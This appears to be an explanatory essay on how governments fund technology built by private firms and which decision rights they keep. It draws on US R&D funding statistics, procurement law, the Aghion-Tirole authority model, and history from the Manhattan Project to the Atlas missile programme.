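# Government-funded technology built by private firms, and who steers it

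## What counts as outsourcing a technology, and what counts as steering it

Governments pay for a great deal of technology that they do not make themselves. They hire companies, universities and non-profit organisations to develop it, or buy products that companies developed for general sale. Who does the work is a separate question from who decides what to build, when to stop and how people may use the result. People often treat these as one question when they conclude that, because governments buy technology and rarely build it, private firms will shape whatever comes next.

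Even the people who make the claim do not all mean the same thing by it. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The Government Can 'Get It Right' on AI* (2023), an opinion piece from a US think tank, called contracting out "the usual approach" for federal AI and argued that it would be a mistake. In July 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported, Radha Plumb, then the Pentagon's AI chief, said that "the pointy end of the spear" in AI was coming from private companies, often with commercial uses in mind. The think tank was referring to the government contracting out its own tasks, while Plumb was describing technology that companies had started for their own reasons.

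Contract totals also do not show how much technology development the government outsources, because much of the money has nothing to do with developing anything new. In *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress, counted about $793 billion in contract commitments for that year. Civilian agencies spent more on drugs and other medical treatments than on any other product, and more on managed health care than on any other service. For the year before, GAO's *Government Contracting* (2025) counted more than $495 billion spent on common products and services such as medical supplies and information technology.

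A firm can also do the work without making the decisions. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, makes this point about uranium enrichment (the Manhattan Project's central industrial task) and the lunar module: private firms were integral to both, while the government planned, scheduled and coordinated them.

### Five roles for a government

In research statistics, the "performer" is the organisation that does the research or development, as distinct from the one that pays for it. Sorting by performer, payer and initiator gives five roles.

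- A builder uses its own staff and laboratories. During the Second World War Britain secretly built the Colossus code-breaking computers, an example in Nextgov's *Funding the future* (2026).
- The owner of a contractor-operated laboratory supplies the money and the mission, and an outside organisation runs the place. The US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had operated under the same contract since 1964 when the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021) described it.
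- A commissioner pays an outsider, by contract or grant, to develop something that does not yet exist. The US government did this with some of the first vacuum-tube computers.
- A customer buys a finished product. The US government was the dominant early buyer of transistors and integrated circuits.
- A regulator sets rules for work that others start and finance. The US Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new airliner design before airlines can carry passengers in it.

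According to the Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress, an agency may set up a contractor-operated laboratory only for a long-term need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as effectively. Many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply there, which makes it easier to recruit scientists. In return, the laboratory must disclose its activities fully to the agency and may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts.

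The government can commission technology through several legal forms, which give it different amounts of influence. Under the U.S. Code (2021), an agency uses a procurement contract when it mainly wants property or services for the government's own direct benefit or use. It uses a grant to support a public purpose when "substantial involvement is not expected" from the agency while the recipient works. It uses a cooperative agreement to support a public purpose when substantial involvement is expected.

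In the strict sense, a government outsources a task when it pays someone else to carry it out but remains responsible for it. Only the contractor-operated laboratory and the commissioned project fit that description. A government that builds a technology itself has not outsourced it. A government acting as a customer buys the result of work that the supplier chose to do, usually at the supplier's own risk and with other buyers in mind, and one acting as a regulator need not pay for development at all.

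Technology that firms finance themselves is therefore a different case. No official approved the project or wrote its specification, and none can end it by withdrawing funding. Most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is in this category, so governments did not outsource it. *The AI Grand Bargain* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025) observed that capital markets were funding AI at scales that would once have required government resources. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) described AI development as mainly private, "with minimal oversight".

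Some cases fall between the roles. Cioaca (2025), in a dissertation on procurement and innovation, points out that US research contracts often carry an implicit promise of later production contracts, so a firm may put its own money into development because it expects public orders. Large purchases can have a similar effect without a research contract. Nextgov notes that the government's early demand for chips drove manufacturers to make them cheaper and more reliable. A customer can also become a commissioner. Open Contracting Partnership's *Ways to buy AI* reports that off-the-shelf purchase is the most common route the organization hears about from the public sector, but an agency that orders a custom system is buying developers' time and services, and has to manage them.

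Other classifications use different categories. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025), which compares several governments' programmes, has one called "State-Corporate Fusion", in which a government gains a presence in private markets through investment funds and state-owned enterprises. A government that owns shares in a firm can have influence that comes from none of the five roles.

### Five decision rights

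Control over a technology can also be divided into the rights to start or stop the project, set the specification, inspect the product, release it and limit its use. A government steers when it holds enough of these decision rights, and knows enough to use them, to change the product or what people do with it. The usual holders of these rights are as follows.

| Decision right | Builder | Owner of a contractor-operated laboratory | Commissioner | Customer | Regulator |
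|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start or stop | Government | Government | Government, for the work it funds | Supplier; the government can only decline to buy | Firm; the regulator can stop it where a statute allows |
| Specify | Government | Government sets the mission, the laboratory most methods | Government under a contract; largely the recipient under a grant | Supplier | Firm, above any legal minimum standard |
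| Inspect | Government | Government | Government, as far as the terms provide | Supplier, apart from the buyer's acceptance tests | Regulator, where a statute gives it access |
| Release | Government | Government, often jointly with the laboratory | Varies with the terms; grant recipients usually publish | Supplier | Firm, unless the law requires approval |
| Limit use | Government | Government | Government for its own use; contract terms for other uses | Government, within the law and the supplier's licence | The law, plus any limits the firm adds |

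A government that builds a technology itself holds every power in the column, including the right to destroy what it made. Britain destroyed Colossus machines in 1945 because, according to Nextgov, it believed the technology was too powerful for peacetime. When a government commissions the work, the last two rows depend heavily on data rights, meaning what it may do with the designs, software and technical data it paid for. When it is a customer, the supplier's licence can matter as much as the law. The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic involved licence limits of this kind.

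### Decisions that officials may not contract out

US policy reserves some of these rights for officials, whoever does the work, and calls the reserved tasks "inherently governmental" functions. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy (2011), part of the White House budget office, based its definition on a statute, under which a function is inherently governmental when it is "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it.

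The office gave agencies two tests, and a task that meets either one qualifies. The first, based on the nature of the task, is whether it uses the sovereign powers of the United States, as arresting or sentencing a person does. The second, based on discretion, is whether the person or firm performing the task commits the government to one course of action among several. A task does not meet the second test if existing policy already limits the choice to an acceptable range and officials can oversee it and, where necessary, give final approval.

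The reserved list includes many of the commissioner's decisions about a technology. Only officials may decide what the government acquires, award a contract, change or terminate it, and accept or reject the product. Only they may select grant recipients and approve federal licences and inspections. The companies and universities that run the government's laboratories may not perform these functions either.

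The policy allows contractors to do a lot below that line. They may choose techniques, decide which research alternatives to explore within the contract's scope, and set how often to test. They may also draft a statement of work, evaluate rival proposals as technical advisers, and carry out inspections. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy classes this second group as "closely associated" with governmental functions and asks agencies to watch it more carefully. One contractor can therefore write the specification and another can check the product, as long as an official makes the decision.

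The ban on contracting out inherently governmental functions has survived a recent rewrite of the federal purchasing rules, according to *Part 7* (2025), the law firm Schwabe's line-by-line comparison of the old and new text on acquisition planning. The rewrite deletes a subpart on competitions between public employees and contractors for the same work, and it directs agencies to plan for commercial products "whenever feasible". In *The Office of Federal Procurement Policy Launches Landmark Update to FAR* (2025), the White House presented the wider overhaul as the most significant reform of commercial buying procedures in over four decades. The overhaul is still under way. Perry and McCabe (2026), in *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) continues to progress*, report that the rule-making council issued proposals covering more than 20 parts of the regulation on June 23, 2026. A push towards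 commercial products moves agencies from commissioning technology to buying it as customers. The ban protects less in that role because, although an official still decides whether to buy, the supplier has already made most of the other decisions.

### When the supplier knows more than the buyer

The right to reject a design gives an agency little control if it cannot tell a good design from a bad one. Suppose an agency pays a firm to develop software that sorts benefit claims. The firm knows of two designs that would work. One makes the fewest errors, while the other reuses code the firm owns and would bring it years of maintenance fees. Several other designs would fail. If nobody at the agency can tell the designs apart, its best option is to approve whichever one the firm recommends, because if it chose blindly it might pick one that fails.

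Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, turned this situation into a model. They call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". Their examples are hierarchies such as a board and its managers, but the reasoning carries over to a buyer that must approve a supplier's plan. In the terms of the example, the agency learns what each design is worth with probability *E*, and the firm does so with probability *e*. The agency's preferred design is worth *B* to it. The firm's preferred design is worth a fraction *α* of that to the agency, on average. An informed agency picks its own favourite, an uninformed one accepts the firm's, and if neither side knows anything there is no project. The agency's expected benefit is then

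*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B* − the agency's cost of learning.

If *B* = 100, *α* = 0.6 and *e* = 0.9, an agency that understands the designs one time in ten can expect 58.6, before subtracting the cost of learning, and gets its own choice in a tenth of cases. If it understands them eight times in ten, it can expect 90.8 with the same legal powers.

As the agency gets better at checking, the firm will investigate less. The firm gains from its own research only when the agency is uninformed and accepts the firm's favourite, so its reward for effort is proportional to 1 − *E*, which falls from 0.9 to 0.2 in the example. This is why Aghion and Tirole argue that a principal may sensibly give up some control to encourage an agent's initiative. The argument assumes that the two sides' interests are not too far apart. Where a bad choice could seriously harm outsiders, the agency may be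 wrong to give up that control.

In the model, overload and urgency shift real authority towards the agent because they leave the principal less time to learn. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy likewise warns that a contractor's work can come so close to the final decision that it pre-empts the official's judgement. If time pressure or operating conditions prevent proper review, having government employees do the work may be the only way to keep control. Otherwise, the policy requires enough trained in-house staff to evaluate the contractor's work independently. The Open Contracting Partnership (2025) gives similar advice on AI, saying that governments need their own people to evaluate tools and manage vendors, and that far more work remains to be done on this.

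Staff also need contact with the people who do the research. The US defence research agency DARPA funds research done outside the agency, and its programme managers used to work out plans with the researchers before anyone wrote a formal contract. The Good Science Project, citing a history by Roland and Shiman, reports that a procurement law later restricted contact between officials and potential contractors. Such limits keep bidding fair, but at DARPA they cut managers off from their best source of knowledge.

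### Political, legal and financial accountability

Steering concerns what a government can change, while accountability concerns who must answer for a decision afterwards. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Publishing information is not enough on this definition, because no particular body has to examine the information or act on it.

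In a system of political accountability, voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate it to ministers or agency heads, who delegate it to civil servants, and each group answers to the one before. This requires an identifiable official who made the decision, a legislature with enough information to question that official, and some way to remove the official or reverse the decision. Contractors are not part of this chain, so legislators usually hold the official responsible for the contract to account. Privately financed technology may have no such official, which partly motivates the argument in Fortune (2026) that elected officials and military leaders should lead debates over military AI, rather than companies through their acceptable-use policies.

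Legal accountability needs a court, a clear legal duty, a party entitled to bring the case and a remedy. Bovens considers it the least ambiguous kind of accountability, because judges work from detailed standards. It can apply to a private firm as easily as to a public body, but only where a legal duty exists. For example, the 2011 policy on inherently governmental functions states that it creates no right enforceable against the government in court.

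Financial accountability needs records, an auditor with access to them and somebody able to act on the findings. Bovens places auditors under a broader "administrative" heading and notes that many of them can expose waste but cannot compel anyone to correct it. Accountability is also weaker when the records contain too little information. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2019 GAO examined the Energy Department's evaluations of the contractors that run its sites and found less information on cost than on technical and administrative performance. As a result, the department could not use the evaluations to judge a contractor's overall cost performance when deciding whether to extend a contract.

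All three become harder as more organisations take part. Bovens discusses the "problem of many hands", in which outsiders cannot tell who contributed what to a decision. Contracting makes this worse, because the official can point to the firm's advice and the firm to the official's approval. Courts can sometimes get round the problem by holding an organisation liable as a whole. Auditors of public spending have a narrower scope because they trace public money, and there may be none to trace when a firm has paid for a technology itself.

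## Where United States research money goes, 1950s to 2025

Each year the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the US National Science Foundation, asks federal agencies how much research and development (R&D) they funded and who did the work. NCSES's *Federal R&D Obligations Increased 4.4% in FY 2024* describes the survey as a census of agencies that fund R&D, except the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. The agencies report "obligations", which are the orders they placed and contracts they awarded during the year, regardless of when payment is due.

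The preliminary total for fiscal 2025, which ended that September, is $194.1 billion. The first column below comes from NCSES's *Preliminary federal obligations for research and experimental development, by agency and performer*, and the second from its *Preliminary federal obligations for research, by agency and performer*. Development is the first column minus the second. Each percentage is a share of its column's total.

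| Performer | All R&D | Research | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | $55.4bn (28.5%) | $21.7bn (22.7%) | $33.7bn (34.1%) |
| Contractor-operated laboratories | $17.8bn (9.2%) | $13.3bn (13.9%) | $4.5bn (4.6%) |
| Businesses | $65.7bn (33.9%) | $11.6bn (12.2%) | $54.1bn (54.8%) |
| Higher education | $42.7bn (22.0%) | $39.1bn (41.1%) | $3.5bn (3.6%) |
| Non-profit organisations | $11.0bn (5.7%) | $8.6bn (9.1%) | $2.3bn (2.4%) |
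| State and local governments, and performers abroad | $1.5bn (0.8%) | $1.0bn (1.0%) | $0.5bn (0.5%) |
| Total | $194.1bn | $95.2bn | $98.8bn |

Most federally funded R&D takes place outside government, even if the contractor-operated laboratories are counted as part of the government, as NCSES has classified them since its survey for 2021 and 2022. Agencies and these laboratories together receive 37.7% of the funding, and recipients outside government receive the rest.

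Private firms get about a third of the research money, more than any other group of recipients. Universities and non-profits together get 27.6%.

### Research goes to universities and development to firms

Firms get about 55% of the development money and about 12% of the research money. NCSES's *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2026) defines research as work to acquire new knowledge, with or without a practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to produce new or improved products and processes. Studying how a material behaves in orbit would be research, while building and testing a prototype satellite would be development.

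The legal form of the payment also differs, which affects the government's say over the work. NCSES's *Federal Funds for Research and Development* (2026) reports that, in fiscal 2024, outsiders received $73.6 billion in R&D money through contracts and $53.2 billion through grants. The Department of Defense used contracts for 91% of its share, while the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, used grants for 93%. Contracts let an agency specify the work, so funding for firms tends to give the government more decision rights, at least on paper, than funding for universities.

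### Four-fifths of the firms' money comes from Defense

The main funders work in very different ways, which the average does not show. In fiscal 2025 they divided their R&D money as follows (smaller categories are omitted).

| Funder | Total | Federal agencies | Contractor-operated laboratories | Businesses | Higher education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | $93.4bn | 31% | 3% | 56% | 6% |
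| Space Force (part of Defense) | $10.7bn | 8% | 4% | 87% | 1% |
| DARPA (part of Defense) | $4.4bn | 7% | 4% | 69% | 16% |
| NIH | $44.1bn | 21% | 1% | 5% | 58% |
| Department of Energy | $16.0bn | 8% | 71% | 14% | 6% |
| NASA | $10.9bn | 16% | 18% | 47% | 17% |
| National Science Foundation | $6.8bn | 1% | 5% | 10% | 79% |
| Department of Agriculture | $3.3bn | 60% | 0% | 1% | 36% |

Defense supplied $52.6 billion of the $65.7 billion that firms received. Without it, firms' share of federal R&D money drops from 34% to 13%.

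Firms' majority share of development money also depends on Defense, which accounts for so much of the total. The department gave firms $49.2 billion, or 60%, of its $82.1 billion in development money. Across the rest of the government, firms received 29% of development money in fiscal 2025 and 45% the year before. An unusual payment by the Department of Commerce, described below, explains much of the difference. NASA is a civilian exception, with about 58% of its development money going to firms.

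Military R&D money can go to contractor-operated laboratories instead of ordinary companies. The Department of Energy's Defense Programs office, which is responsible for nuclear weapons, sent 75% of its R&D money to such laboratories. The department's naval reactor programme sent 93% to businesses.

The laboratories may be more important than their 9% share suggests. In NCSES's *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*, the 41 centres in this category reported spending $31.8 billion on R&D, 98.4% of it federal money. This is well above the $17.8 billion that agencies say they committed. Part of the gap may come from how work is classified. Idaho National Laboratory, for example, now reports all its work as R&D except manufacturing and security projects, as other Energy Department laboratories do. Twelve centres spent more than $1 billion each, led by Sandia with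 $4.7 billion and Los Alamos with $4.1 billion.

Some of these centres exist to help the government judge other people's work. When the Congressional Research Service reviewed them in 2021, 27 of the 42 were R&D laboratories, ten did studies and analysis, and five did systems engineering, which can include evaluating programmes run by commercial firms. Funding these centres can give an agency the technical knowledge it needs to use its decision rights. The higher-education column also includes some similar organisations, such as the Defense Department's University Affiliated Research Centers, which have the same kind of long-term relationship with their funding agency.

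### How much the government's own staff do

The 28.5% recorded for federal agencies overstates what government employees build. According to a footnote in NCSES's table, the figure covers the agencies' own R&D, the cost of administering R&D, and transfers between agencies. Administration includes managing contracts with outsiders, so the salary of an official who oversees a missile contract can fall under "federal agencies" even though a company is developing the missile.

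In fiscal 2024, transfers made up $15.8 billion of the agencies' $51.1 billion, by NCSES's count. Most of this, $11.2 billion, moved between parts of the Defense Department. The agency that receives the money may do the work itself or hire a contractor. If none of the transferred money counted as government work, the agencies' share for that year would be 18.1% instead of 26.3%. The lower figure leaves out some work the agencies must have done themselves with transferred money, but it still includes the cost of administering work done by others.

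NCSES's *R&D Performance within Federal Facilities Totaled $49.1 Billion in FY 2024* reports on a separate survey of facilities that the government both owns and operates. Contractors working on site received $15.0 billion of the total, and the other $34.1 billion paid for federal employees, military personnel, trainees, equipment, supplies and administration. Contractors made up 42,271 of the 183,523 people doing R&D at these facilities. They received 39% of the spending at Defense facilities and 11% at the others.

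That $34.1 billion equals about 18% of the year's R&D obligations. The comparison is rough because the facilities survey measures money spent during the year, while the obligations survey measures commitments that may take several years to spend. Still, both calculations suggest that the share of federally funded R&D done by government staff is closer to a fifth than to the 28.5% in the headline table.

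A rise in R&D obligations at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, also distorts the preliminary 2025 figure. These obligations rose from $1.3 billion to an estimated $8.0 billion, which NCSES attributes mostly to money from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The institute recorded $7.6 billion of its total under "federal agencies". Excluding the institute lowers the agencies' share to 25.7% and raises the firms' share to 35.2%.

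Something similar probably happened during the COVID-19 pandemic. The agencies' share reached 38% in fiscal 2021, but this peak may be due more to how officials recorded the pandemic money than to vaccine work in government laboratories. R&D obligations at the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which funds emergency vaccines and drugs, rose from $736 million in 2019 to $33.9 billion in 2021. The authority does little R&D itself. In fiscal 2025 it placed 75% of its money with firms and recorded 9% under federal agencies.

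### Performers' shares since the 1950s

Firms used to receive a much larger share of the federal R&D budget. NCSES's *Federal obligations for research and development, by performer* begins in fiscal 1967, when firms received 59.8%, agencies 20.5%, universities 8.8% and contractor-operated laboratories 7.7%. The firms' share was down to 38.7% by 2000. It rose to 44.3% in 2008 as defence development grew, then fell to 36.9% in 2015 and 30.9% the following year.

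That last drop comes mainly from a new definition. Since fiscal 2016, NCSES has excluded Defense spending on upgrades to systems already in the field or approved for full production, along with some software pilot programmes. This work came to $47.6 billion in fiscal 2025, and firms received 87% of it. Adding it back approximates the old definition and raises firms' share to 44.4% ($107.3 billion of $241.6 billion). This removes about ten points of the apparent 26-point fall since 1967.

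NCSES's *Federal obligations for development, by performer* puts the firms' share of development money at 74% in 1967 and 55% in 2025, but the same correction, adding back the excluded Defense work, raises the 2025 figure to about 65%. There is good reason to prefer the higher figure if upgrading a fighter aircraft counts as developing technology.

Much of the rest of the long decline comes from a change in what the government buys. Research rose from 28% of federal R&D obligations in 1967 to 49% in 2025 (39% if the excluded Defense work is counted). Universities do much of the research, so their share of all federal R&D money rose from 8.8% to 22.0%.

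NCSES's *U.S. R&D expenditures, by source of funds and performing sector* covers the years before 1967, using what the organizations that performed the research report spending. In 1953, firms performed 51% of federally funded R&D, government laboratories 36%, and universities 5%. The firms' share peaked at 64% in 1959.

Extended to 2023, this series gives firms a much smaller share of federally funded R&D than the agencies' own reports do. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) reports that the federal government funded $142 billion of R&D in 2023, in 2017 dollars. The government's own facilities and the contractor-operated laboratories performed $61 billion of this R&D, universities $44 billion and businesses $27 billion. Businesses therefore performed 19%, compared with 37% in the agencies' reports for fiscal 2023.

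This large disagreement makes any precise figure for firms doubtful, though both methods put their share well below half. The methods also diverged for 2009, when, according to NCSES, agencies reported $141 billion in R&D obligations and performers reported $127 billion in federal funding. Better survey methods and revised definitions have since made the difference in totals less apparent. The remaining gap for businesses may come partly from agencies and companies counting different things as R&D, since some companies stopped reporting spending that did not meet the official definition in the 2023 survey.

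### The federal share of national R&D

The government's share of total US R&D funding has changed much more than the way it divides its own research money. According to NCSES, the federal government funded 54% of US R&D in 1953 and 67% in 1964. Its share fell below half in 1979, business funding overtook it in 1980, and by 2000 it was 25%.

NCSES estimates that US R&D totaled $993 billion in 2024, the latest year in the series. The federal government funded about 19% of it and businesses about 75%. Changes in how companies report R&D mean that figures from 2023 onwards are not fully comparable with earlier ones, but these changes are far too small to explain a decline this large.

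Adjusted for inflation, federal research funding almost doubled between 1964 and 2024, from $78 billion to $148 billion (both in 2017 dollars). Business funding rose about sixteenfold over the same period, from $36 billion to $592 billion. As a share of gross domestic product, federally funded R&D fell from 1.86% in 1964 to 0.63% in 2024, while business-funded R&D rose from under 1% in the 1960s to 2.54% in 2024.

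The claim that private firms shape new technology has its best statistical support where firms spend their own money, as the developers of frontier AI mostly do, because officials then have no contract to change or end. For comparison, federal agencies committed $9.4 billion to research and development in all computer and information sciences in fiscal 2025, about 5% of their total R&D obligations.

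## 1940 to 1972: wartime contracts, national laboratories and Apollo

Before the Second World War, the US government designed and built many of its own weapons. The Army ran arsenals and the Navy ran shipyards, both staffed by government employees. John Garand, a civilian engineer at the Army's Springfield Armory in Massachusetts, designed the standard American infantry rifle of the war. The Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934 reserved roughly every second new warship for navy yards, with some exceptions. The government built these weapons itself and had the right to make every decision about them. But private companies designed most of its aircraft.

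Before the war, firms made plenty of military equipment but did little research for the government, which hired them mainly for production engineering and manufacturing. The Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), usually called the Bell Report after the bureau's director, David Bell, put all federal research and development before the war at about $100 million a year. Defence spending rose from 1.2% of gross national product in 1939 to 38% at its wartime peak, according to Marcus in *Studies of the Defense Contracting Process*. He attributes the growing role of private firms partly to this increase and partly to a transfer of responsibility for defence production from public agencies to companies.

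### Contracts for wartime science

Vannevar Bush was an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution, a private research organisation. He wanted the US government to mobilise scientists before the country entered the war. In June 1940 he won President Roosevelt's approval for a National Defense Research Committee in less than ten minutes, according to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010). A year later Roosevelt created the larger Office of Scientific Research and Development and made Bush its director, reporting directly to him.

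Bush's office ran few laboratories of its own. Its divisions were led largely by scientists on loan from universities and companies. They agreed with the armed services on which problems to study, found a laboratory for each one, and signed a contract for the research. Over the war the office spent roughly half a billion dollars through more than 2,200 contracts. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where physicists worked on radar, received the most money. Many contractors could keep the patents on their inventions as long as the government got a free licence.

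In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used data on every invention the office funded to study how the spending affected the places where the inventors worked. They found that it helped create technology clusters across the country, with more high-technology start-ups and jobs, and that these effects lasted until at least the 1970s. They attribute this to self-sustaining growth and to the advantages researchers and firms gain from being near each other. The government's choice of who did the work therefore affected where private innovation happened decades after the contracts ended.

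In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat point out that people who want a wartime effort on some other problem tend to invoke the Manhattan Project, although the atomic bomb was one of dozens of programmes that Bush's office started. They think several of the office's methods remain useful, especially in a crisis, but warn against generalising too far from a world war.

### Who did what in the Manhattan Project

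The federal government first funded atomic research in February 1940, with $6,000. By the end of the war the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had spent about $2.2 billion on factories, towns and university research. Companies and universities employed most of the people who did the work.

The project pursued two bomb fuels, uranium-235 and plutonium. Engineers had to separate uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, from the ordinary kind. They made plutonium by exposing uranium to neutrons in a reactor. Four of the main contractors divided the work as follows.

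| Contractor | Main sites | Work |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont | Hanford, Washington; Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Designed and built the plutonium reactors and separation plants, and ran those at Hanford |
| Tennessee Eastman | Oak Ridge | Ran the electromagnetic uranium plant, which Stone & Webster had designed and built |
| Union Carbide | Oak Ridge | Ran the gaseous diffusion plant, which separated uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers |
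| University of California | Los Alamos, New Mexico; Berkeley, California | Held the contract for the laboratory that designed the bombs; its Berkeley laboratory developed the electromagnetic method |

At Los Alamos, the University of California handled only business matters such as payroll and purchasing, while the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, took his orders from General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project.

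DuPont had far more responsibility, and it had not wanted the job. According to OSTI's *DuPont Company*, a history from the US Department of Energy, Groves courted the firm in the autumn of 1942. DuPont's engineers spent a week reviewing the research and concluded that regular plutonium production in 1945 was unlikely even on favourable assumptions, but the company still accepted. Its contract was a form of cost-plus, which repays a supplier's costs and adds a fee. Critics had called DuPont a "merchant of death" after the First World War, so its leaders refused to make a profit and limited the fee to one dollar. The government received all patent rights and, in return, protected the company against any losses or liabilities. Congress extended this protection to nuclear contractors more generally in 1957.

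DuPont insisted on "complete control" of the plutonium work. This mainly affected the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, whose scientists had developed the reactor and now had to play a subordinate part. Groves welcomed the arrangement because putting one experienced firm in charge would spare him from coordinating academics with industry.

### How much control the contractors had

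Roosevelt kept control of the decision to build a bomb. In October 1941 he told Bush to move quickly on research but not to begin production without further authorisation. He approved full-scale plants in December 1942. Between those dates, a group handled broad policy. Its members were Bush, the chemist James Conant, the vice president, the secretary of war and the Army's chief of staff.

Officials found it harder to control the choice of technical method, because the people who understood each method best were usually the ones who wanted to build it. In November 1942 Groves asked a committee chaired by Warren Lewis of MIT, with three members from DuPont, to review the options. They recommended building only a small electromagnetic plant, because they doubted that the method could produce a militarily useful amount of uranium-235. Conant disagreed, and the two sides settled on a compromise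 plant. Without scientists such as Conant, the government would have had little basis for questioning the committee, but he was serving only temporarily, while president of Harvard.

Contractors' scientists could still push the project in a direction they favoured. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, repeatedly lobbied to expand the electromagnetic plant that used his method, and in 1943 he persuaded Groves to double it. Lawrence need not have misled anyone, because estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb had just tripled and the rival gaseous diffusion method was in serious trouble. The episode fits Aghion and Tirole's argument that a principal may gain from an agent's initiative when the two want much the same thing.

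Groves also overruled contractors and stopped their work. In January 1943 he stunned the firms building the electromagnetic plant by demanding that its first "racetrack", an oval of magnets and vacuum tanks, start up by July 1. The plant missed the deadline by months. When the magnets shorted out in December, Groves arrived and shut the racetrack down himself. But Tennessee Eastman made many of the engineering decisions, such as choosing a rectangular layout for the plant's second stage, partly to simplify maintenance.

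The contractors had little say over the use of the bomb. President Truman made that decision, with advice from a committee under the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. The committee met executives from DuPont, Union Carbide, Tennessee Eastman and Westinghouse on June 1, 1945, largely to ask how long other countries would need to build similar plants. Some scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory tried to limit the bomb's use but did not change the plan. A group under James Franck proposed demonstrating it to other nations first, and 70 people signed a petition to Truman, written by the physicist Leo Szilard, for moral limits on its use.

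The contractors therefore shared only one of the five decision rights with the government, the right to specify, and they used it mostly on engineering questions. Officials could start and stop the work, inspect it, and decide on release and use. The government also owned the main production plants. Whether the bomb counts as a public or private invention depends on whether one classifies it by who made these decisions or by who did the work.

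DuPont could also leave. In September 1945 it asked Groves to find a new operator for Hanford, and it held to its plan to withdraw the next year despite a strong plea from the secretary of war. When the government wanted new reactors at Savannah River, South Carolina, in 1950, DuPont asked for full responsibility for their design, construction and initial operation, and for a letter from Truman confirming that the project mattered to national security. It ran the site until 1989. The government could not easily find another firm with DuPont's engineering experience, so the company could set conditions.

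Officials had much more control over the work than accountability for it. Gosling notes that secrecy let them make decisions with little regard for peacetime politics. Groves could count on money as long as the White House supported him. Very few members of Congress knew what the money was for, so Congress could hardly question the officials spending it.

### From wartime plants to national laboratories

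In 1947 a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the Army's nuclear plants and laboratories and kept the contractors that ran them. The Bell Report credits Bush's office with pioneering the contractor-operated laboratory. The commission made the arrangement permanent and added more laboratories, the forerunners of today's national laboratories.

The government kept the system partly because it helped with recruitment. In 1997 Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, wrote that nuclear weapons work was inherently governmental, but that the government had realised it could not attract the talent it needed as civil servants. His account appears in *Who's Doing Work for Government* (Guttman, 2002), US Senate testimony by a lawyer who had spent decades studying federal contracting. The Bureau of the Budget had given a similar explanation in 1962, adding that the government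 still kept most of the control it would have over its own laboratories.

Because the government owned the laboratories and factories, it could change operators without losing them. When DuPont left Hanford in 1946, General Electric took over the site, including its reactors. If DuPont had owned the reactors, its departure could have stopped plutonium production.

Owning the laboratories did not guarantee that officials understood what happened inside them. Guttman reports that the Bureau of the Budget first tried in the mid-1950s to address the problem of official control over the contractors that ran them. In 1980 a Senate subcommittee under David Pryor found that the Energy Department, which had inherited the laboratories, had about 20,000 federal employees alongside 100,000 to 200,000 contractor staff. If the contractors' own documents were accurate, the subcommittee said, it was hard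 to see "what, if anything, is left for officials to do". A small expert staff can supervise a large workforce, so those numbers alone do not prove that the department had lost control. But the subcommittee also examined who wrote the department's work.

### Two ways to build a missile

In the 1950s the Army and the Air Force both wanted long-range missiles, but they organised the work very differently. The Army kept to the arsenal model. At Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, a team under the German-born engineer Wernher von Braun designed the Redstone and Jupiter missiles, then built and tested early examples in the Army's own shops. Chrysler manufactured later ones. Army engineers could judge the company's work from experience because they had already met many of the problems it would face.

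The Air Force had no comparable team when it began a crash programme to build Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, in 1954, so it hired Ramo-Wooldridge, a company that two former Hughes Aircraft executives had founded the year before. The firm provided "systems engineering and technical direction", which in practice meant working out how the parts of the missile should fit together, reviewing other companies' designs and telling those companies what to change. The Air Force signed the contracts and made the formal decisions.

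Jensen's *The Nonprofit Aerospace Corporation as Third Party Systems Architect-Engineer* describes how the Air Force divided a missile or spacecraft into major subsystems, gave each to an "associate contractor", and then hired an independent firm as technical adviser across all of them. This let the Air Force draw on many companies instead of handing the whole system to one manufacturer, but the method depended heavily on the adviser's independence.

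Ramo-Wooldridge's independence was doubtful from the start because its financial backer, Thompson Products, made aircraft parts. The Air Force barred Ramo-Wooldridge from making hardware for the missiles it supervised, but other companies still had to show their designs to a potential competitor. Complaints grew after the firm merged with Thompson in 1958 to form the company later called TRW. A congressional committee pressed for a non-profit replacement, and in 1960 the Air Force sponsored the Aerospace Corporation, which took over much of the advisory work.

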